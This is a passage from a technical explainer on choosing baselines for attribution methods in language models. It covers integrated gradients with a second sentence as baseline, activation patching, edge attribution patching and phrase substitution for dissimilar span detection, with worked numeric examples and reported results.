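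In this model, with a zero baseline, moving a word only moves its scores to another column. Real encoders respond to word order, so moving a word would change their scores somewhat with any baseline. The swapped baseline adds a much larger effect that comes from the method, not the encoder.

### Unequal lengths

Most pairs of sentences have different numbers of tokens, which makes the subtraction impossible. Möller and colleagues plot one such pair, "outside in the yard, the kitten is chased by the dog" and "the dog is running after the cat in the garden", which have 15 and 13 tokens respectively, including full stops and markers. If we line them up from the left, "kitten" happens to fall opposite "cat", but "dog" in the first sentence falls opposite the end marker of the second, and the first sentence's last two tokens have nothing opposite them.

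A padding baseline always has the same length as its text. When two sentences serve as baselines for each other, the user has to lengthen the shorter one with filler, and the filler's position affects the scores. For example, suppose the small model compares "the cat sleeps" with "cat naps" and represents both "the" and the filler as (0, 0), so the similarity is still 2.1. If the filler comes after "naps", the pair of "cat" tokens scores 0.8, and so does the pair "the" and "naps". If the filler comes before "cat", both pairs score 0, and the only nonzero entry is the −0.05 seen earlier.

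In a real encoder, the filler also removes the main advantage of the swap, because a sentence with visible padding is no longer ordinary text. Its embedding may differ from that of the original sentence. Many encoders compute the sentence embedding by averaging over all positions, so the filler would change the average even if it had no other effect. Hiding it with the attention mask would also hide the real word at the other end of the path. The padded medical prompts of Achara and colleagues showed how much such fillers can change the result.

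### Ordinary integrated gradients with the other sentence as baseline

One could give up on the matrix and use ordinary integrated gradients. Hold b fixed as the text to compare with, explain the score as a function of a alone, and use b as the baseline for a. By completeness, the attributions sum to

$$f(a,b) - f(b,b)$$

For embeddings of length 1, this is c − 1, which is half the total of the swapped matrix and again never positive. The baseline is now the best possible match for b, so everything in a can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. The attributions then explain why a is less similar to b than b is to itself.

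In the small model, b scores 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25 with itself, so the total is 2.1 − 2.25 = −0.15. "Cat" gets 0 and "sleeps" gets −0.15. This again violates Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that attributions reflect only the input, not the baseline, because the score of "sleeps" depends on "naps", a word that isn't in a.

Cosine similarity also reaches its maximum of 1 at the baseline, so its gradient there is zero. A method that uses only the gradient at the baseline would therefore give every word a score of zero. Integrated gradients also uses gradients further along the path, but the early steps add little. In the example, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.990 over the whole path, and less than a quarter of this fall occurs in the first half.

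*IG2* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It introduces a variant of integrated gradients whose path is built from repeated gradient steps, and uses it to explain a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The baselines are other real questions. Those from the same class as the input proved "confusing", so the method averages only over questions from other classes. This is probably because the model's output is nearly the same for two questions of the same class, so the attributions sum to almost zero. The same problem arises with two similar sentences, for which c − 1 is close to zero. But *IG2* tested a classifier of single questions, so its result is only indirect evidence about sentence encoders.

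### Attempts to repair the swap

Aligning the words before subtracting would remove the dependence on position, but it produces the middle column of the table, where "cat" is at zero. The better the alignment, the more of the shared content disappears. Aligning "kitten" with "cat" also requires knowing which words correspond, which is what we wanted to learn from the matrix. And rearranging a sentence can change its meaning. Aligning "dog bites man" with "man bites dog" makes the two texts identical and the whole matrix zero, although an encoder that responds to word order may give the original sentences quite different embeddings.

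A curved path that passes close to real words would deal with the unnatural points in between. It can also give a shared word a non-zero score if it moves that word away and back. But the total depends only on the ends of the path, as Sarpong and Commey point out for path methods in general, so it would still be −‖s(a) − s(b)‖² and not the similarity.

Since we know the baseline terms, we could add them back. For embeddings of length 1, the similarity is 1 plus half the sum of the matrix. This recovers the score exactly but doesn't say which tokens earned it. The Eberle and colleagues paper starts from an expansion that shows where the missing part went. For a linear encoder, it reads

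$$f(a,b) = s(r_a)\cdot s(r_b) + \big[s(a)-s(r_a)\big]\cdot s(r_b) + s(r_a)\cdot\big[s(b)-s(r_b)\big] + \sum_{ij}A_{ij}$$

With the swapped baseline, the example becomes 2.1 = 2.1 − 0.1 + 0.15 − 0.05. The constant 2.1 on the right is s(b) · s(a), the similarity we wanted to explain. The swap leaves it undivided and distributes only a small correction. Eberle and colleagues avoid this by placing the reference point almost at zero, where only the pair terms remain for the type of encoder they consider.

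Dividing the missing amount equally among the pairs doesn't help. The matrix sums to −0.05 and the similarity is 2.1, so each of the four pairs would gain 2.15/4, or about 0.54. "Cat" and "cat" would then score the same as "cat" and "naps", and "sleeps" and "naps" would come last with 0.49, although a zero baseline puts them second. Attributing the two self-similarities to tokens and using those scores to fill the gap would require a neutral baseline, and anyone who has one can explain the original pair with it directly.

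Bardhan and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem when they used single collisions as baselines. They addressed it by averaging the attributions over many baselines, as expected gradients does, using about 200 collisions. When they retrained their classifier on only the highest-ranked features, the features chosen with averaged baselines gave better accuracy than those chosen with a baseline of zeros, for up to about 15 features.

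The same can be done with sentences, if the baselines are many unrelated sentences instead of the partner. Suppose we draw them independently for a and b, and their mean embedding is m. The average matrix then sums to

$$\big[s(a)-m\big]\cdot\big[s(b)-m\big]$$

If m is zero, this is exactly the similarity. In the small model, let the baseline words average (0.1, 0.1) at each position, so that m is (0.2, 0.2). "Cat" and "cat" score 0.82, "sleeps" and "naps" 0.71, "cat" and "naps" 0.01, and "sleeps" and "cat" −0.18, for a total of 1.36. The shared word again has the highest score. The draws need to be independent, because using the same sentence for both texts in each draw would add an extra 1, as padding does (for embeddings of length 1 with a mean of zero). Each baseline sentence would still have to match the length of the text it is compared with. This baseline may work, because the two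 sentences no longer serve as baselines for each other.

Finally, one could reverse the signs of the swapped matrix. Its entries then add up to the squared distance between the sentence embeddings, which is 0.05 in the example. For "cat sleeps" and "cat naps", all of that distance is attributed to the two verbs. This is a sensible explanation of how the sentences differ, provided that their words are aligned, but it doesn't explain why their similarity is as high as 2.1.

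## When is a second sentence the right baseline?

A second sentence works as a baseline when the question is about the difference between two texts. Suppose someone searches for "hotel Rome", and the search engine ranks "cheap hotel Rome" above "cheap hostel Oslo". We could ask why the first text gets a high score, or why it gets a higher score than the second.

The two questions have different answers in a small model that adds up token embeddings. The embeddings are (1, 1) for "cheap", (2, 0) for "hotel", (1, 0) for "hostel", (0, 3) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Oslo". The query's embedding is (2, 3), so its dot products with the embeddings of the two texts are 18 and 10. The table shows the attributions from ordinary integrated gradients for the first text, with the query held fixed.

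| Word | Zero baseline | Other text as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 5 | 0 |
| hotel | 4 | 2 |
| Rome | 9 | 6 |
| Sum | 18 | 8 |

The word "cheap" adds 5 to both scores, so it helps explain the score of 18 but not the 8-point gap between the two texts. Its correct attribution for the gap is therefore zero. The swapped baseline failed because the score measured similarity to the baseline itself, but here the score measures similarity to the query, which is a third text.

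### Pairs of prompts

Interpretability researchers often construct such pairs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses "The keys on the cabinet" as the clean prompt, whose output is being explained, and "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted prompt, which serves as the baseline. The prompts line up word for word and differ in one place. A model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is", so the paper measures the output as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

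Other studies use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a corrupted one about the Colosseum, the output is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels, such as a signal that the next word should be a city.

Attributing the change in output to tokens is pointless when the two sentences differ by only one word. By completeness, that word gets the whole change and the others get zero, and we could calculate the change by running the model once on each sentence. Researchers instead attribute it to components inside the network, such as attention heads.

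The basic method, activation patching, saves a component's output, or activation, on one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". If inserting an activation from "The Louvre is in" moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about the landmark. Pairing the prompt with its Italian translation would locate the components that track the language. A pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden doesn't reveal the components that recognise a political leader, because those components behave the same way on both prompts.

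### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, and patching them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of patching every edge at once by multiplying the change in each activation by a gradient at the clean prompt. Like a plain gradient, this estimate fails where the output has flattened out, so Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients.

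Their method first runs the model on both prompts and stores the activation of every component u, which is z_u on the clean prompt and z′_u on the corrupted one. It then blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, x and x′, in m steps. For each blend, it computes the gradient of a loss L with respect to h_v, the input of each later component v. The loss is usually the output with its sign reversed. The score of the edge from u to v is

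$$S_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial h_v}$$

A positive score means that corrupting the edge should make the clean answer less likely.

For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section, with a clean value of 2 and a corrupted value of 0, the plain method gives a score of 0 and the five-step version gives 0.8.

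Edge scores, unlike the attributions of ordinary integrated gradients, need not add up to the difference in output. The token embeddings follow a straight path, but the activations deeper in the network generally follow a curve. A variant that blends the activations directly worked about as well but is slower.

Finally, the method selects a circuit, a small set of edges that should be enough to reproduce the behaviour. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the full model outputs b on the clean prompt and b′ on the corrupted one, a circuit with output c has a faithfulness of

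$$\frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

They used six tasks. The table gives GPT-2 small's average output for four of them. The first two rows are differences in logits and the last two are differences in probability.

| Task | Change | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the milk, Mary or John? | second "John" becomes "Sally" | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Country of a capital | "Tirana" becomes "Brasilia" | 6.12 | −6.72 |
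| A year after 1741 | 1741 becomes 1701 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| Singular or plural verb | "keys" becomes "key" | 0.16 | −0.16 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended in 2017 that a baseline have an output near zero, and only the first baseline does. Its scores explain why the model prefers Mary to John rather than having no preference. The capital baseline produces a confident answer, so its scores explain a switch from Brazil to Albania.

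The circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from the plain method on all six tasks. On the capital task, their faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On the verb task, the plain method found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. But on the Mary and John task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference, while circuits from one-at-a-time patching exceeded 0.8. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) later checked both methods using circuits that kept 5 per cent of the edges. Faithfulness was above 0.3 in all 69 cases with integrated gradients, with a median of 0.90, but below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases with the plain method.

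The faithfulness test uses the same corrupted prompt that produced the attribution scores. This works for a question about that contrast, but a high faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit would also be faithful with a different corrupted prompt.

Hanna and colleagues needed only five steps along the path, and three would probably have been enough. They suggest this is because the activations for two similar prompts lie close together, unlike those for a photograph and a black image. They also tried averaging only the gradients at the two prompts, without any blends in between, and this did about as well on every task except verb agreement. So the blends seem to matter little when both ends of the path are real text, and a user who distrusts them can often leave them out.

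### What exactly changes between the prompts

You can use the same clean prompt to study several questions, depending on how you corrupt it. Heimersheim and Nanda list possible corruptions of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | the answer and its position in the sentence |
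| Mary and John … Mary | the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | whether any name occurs twice |

A component that tracks only the position of the answer has the same activation in the clean prompt and in the second row's prompt, so the factor z′_u − z_u is zero, and so are the scores of all edges leaving that component. The user can find it only by using the corruption in the first row.

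Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, apply the method to models that do have a mask token. They compare Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, which write from left to right, with two diffusion models that other researchers made from them by further training. Kong and colleagues use masks only to mark where the answer goes, and keep them identical in both prompts, even though masks would seem an obvious baseline for diffusion models. To corrupt a prompt, they change meaningful words or numbers, such as the names in a story or a year (1352 becomes 1301). This lets them give both kinds of model the same contrast. Masking a name would have tested how a model handles a known name compared with an unknown one, and the left-to-right models have no learned mask to use for that test.

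The comparison used the 1,000 highest-scoring edges from each model. In an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning ahead, the average layer of the attributions, weighted by their size, was 16.5 in Qwen and 4.8 in the diffusion model made from it. In the story task, the averages were 17.5 and 20.4, so attribution did not shift to earlier layers. The puzzle's corruption is less controlled than the others because it raises the target number by one and also shuffles the numbers available for reaching it. Components that only track the order of the numbers can therefore also receive attribution.

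Kong and colleagues also tried a different name swap in the story task. The overlap between the edges of the two kinds of model rose to 0.39, at least double the value for either pair of models with the original swap. The average layers were 16.2 and 19.1, which still shows no early shift. Changing the baseline therefore changed the list of important edges but not the conclusion about depth.

### Replacing a word with a natural alternative

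The same idea works for ordinary attributions to words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes new features of Captum, a widely used attribution library. The paper recommends a baseline that fits the context, such as one city in place of another, because removing or padding tokens produces text unlike natural language.

One example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as the pieces to explain and gives each a replacement, such as "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". "Palm Coast" counts as one piece because replacing only "Palm" would create a city that doesn't exist. In the reported results, which use Shapley values, "Palm Coast" gets 1.08 for golfing and −0.88 for hiking. The output is a log-probability, so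 1.08 corresponds to making golfing about 2.9 times as likely.

Suppose a model gives "golf" a log-probability of −2.0 when Dave lives in Palm Coast. If we replace the city and state together, the attribution score depends on which replacement we choose.

| Alternative | Log-probability of "golf" | Attribution of "Palm Coast, FL" |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, WA | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Orlando, FL | −2.1 | 0.1 |
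| Augusta, GA | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Living in Palm Coast makes golf more likely compared with living in Seattle, but less likely compared with living in Augusta, which hosts a famous tournament. Using Orlando as the baseline leaves out most of what Palm Coast shares with the rest of Florida.

Captum can also draw the alternative at random from a list, such as common first names. The attribution then compares Dave with a typical name on the list, so the result depends on which names are included. If the list contains only men's names, the attribution will miss most of the effect of gender. As with expected gradients, the average can also hide differences between the alternatives. In the table, the average is 0.1, although two of the three cities make a large difference.

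Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping correlated pieces of text, such as a city and state or a name and pronoun, and replacing them together. But their own results list the city and state separately, so the calculation probably included unnatural sentences that put places such as Palm Coast in the wrong state, even though the replacement words were natural on their own.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared natural replacements with random noise added to the token embeddings. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching with noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, two to five times as high as the peak with natural replacements. In the Mary and John task, noise made one attention head appear harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda recommend natural replacements of the same token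 length, which keep the prompt in distribution. They do not call the results from noise illusory. Some disagreement between the methods is expected, because patching with noise compares a recognisable landmark with an unrecognisable one, while patching with a natural replacement compares two recognisable landmarks.

### Finding the words that lower a similarity score

*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) uses a second sentence with sentence encoders. Dissimilar span detection is the task of marking the words or phrases where two sentences differ in meaning. Given "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill", a good method marks "bird flies" and "car rides".

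Their method copies phrases from the first sentence into the second and measures whether the similarity rises. It tries every phrase, from single words up to the whole sentence, in every possible position. If the original similarity is 0.6, replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies" makes the sentences identical and raises it to 1.0, a gain of 0.4. Each word collects the gains from the phrases that include it, in order of phrase length, and the method combines them as

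$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{gain}_i}{i}$$

If phrases of one, two and three words gave gains of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the score would be (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.13)/3, or about 0.13. Dividing each gain by i, the number of words in the phrase, gives less weight to long phrases, which also assign credit to irrelevant neighbouring words such as "the". The method marks every word whose score exceeds a threshold.

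Lozano and colleagues built a test set of 1,000 English sentence pairs. A language model rewrote parts of each sentence, and people labelled the changes and corrected the rewritten phrases where needed. Of the 1,296 changed phrases, half keep the original meaning and half change it. The F1 score combines precision with the share of the correct words that were found, and 1 is the best score. The table separates pairs that differ in meaning from those that differ only in wording.

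| Method | All pairs | With a difference | Without a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.463 | 0.223 | 0.782 |
| SHAP | 0.366 | 0.131 | 0.434 |
| Substitution, same encoder as LIME | 0.469 | 0.423 | 0.529 |
| Substitution, larger encoder | 0.547 | 0.459 | 0.666 |
| Mark every word not in the other sentence | 0.311 | 0.542 | 0.003 |
| Mark nothing | 0.429 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With the same encoder, substitution finds real differences much better than LIME, which removes or masks words. It also took 11 minutes, compared with 33 hours for LIME. But substitution marks more harmless rewordings, so the overall scores are almost equal. SHAP's best result used a smaller encoder, so comparing it with substitution is less fair. Marking every word the two sentences don't share beats substitution on the pairs with a difference, so part of substitution's advantage may come from sensitivity to wording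 rather than meaning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, reached 0.750 overall, and a RoBERTa model trained on the task reached 0.690. But these models judge whether the meaning differs and don't explain the encoder's score. Because the test measures agreement with people, it can count an accurate explanation as an error. For example, if an encoder barely distinguishes "restored" from "destroyed", an accurate explanation of its score would give those words little weight.

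The marked phrases helped Lozano and colleagues classify pairs from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset. They first used similarity alone, then added the condition that the method marked no differences, which raised accuracy from 0.720 to 0.808 with one encoder and from 0.795 to 0.868 with another. Their own dataset tests the method only on fairly easy material, because matching phrases always occur in the same order in both sentences.

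### Conditions for using a second sentence

A second sentence is the right baseline only if the question is about a difference between the two sentences and the model's outputs for them differ. The documentation of *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, warns that a paraphrase that preserves the answer gives no useful signal as a baseline. If the clean prompt scores 3.80 and its paraphrase 3.79, the attributions explain a difference of only 0.01. The toolkit uses paraphrases after finding a circuit, to check that the circuit still works when the wording changes.

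Methods that subtract activations or embeddings also need aligned token positions. Choosing a replacement with the same number of tokens is easier than fixing a mismatch with padding. Captum's word replacement and the phrase substitution of Lozano and colleagues don't need aligned positions because they run the model on complete texts.

The change between the two sentences should be small enough for the user to name what differs, but a single pair rarely supports a general claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, rather than gradient approximations, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompt pairs was often about half its mean. They advise repeating the analysis on resampled data and varying the corruption. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*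 (2026) reports that differently worded templates activate distinct circuits. It analyses each template separately because an average across templates may not describe any of them.

Finally, the output should not itself measure similarity to the baseline. Dissimilar span detection is an exception because its only aim is to find what keeps the similarity below its maximum.

A sentence encoder can meet all these conditions if there is a third text, as in the hotel search. Integrated Jacobians can then use the lower-ranked text b as the baseline for the higher-ranked text a, and a neutral input r as the baseline for the query q. The matrix sums to

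$$\big[f(a,q) - f(b,q)\big] - \big[f(a,r) - f(b,r)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference we want to explain. The second is zero if r is equally similar to both texts, which is a weaker requirement than having no similarity to either. No term compares padding with padding, so the extra 1 that causes problems with unmodified encoders doesn't arise. In the hotel example, with zeros as the query's baseline, the pair of "hotel" tokens scores 2, the pair of "Rome" tokens scores 6, and every other pair scores 0.
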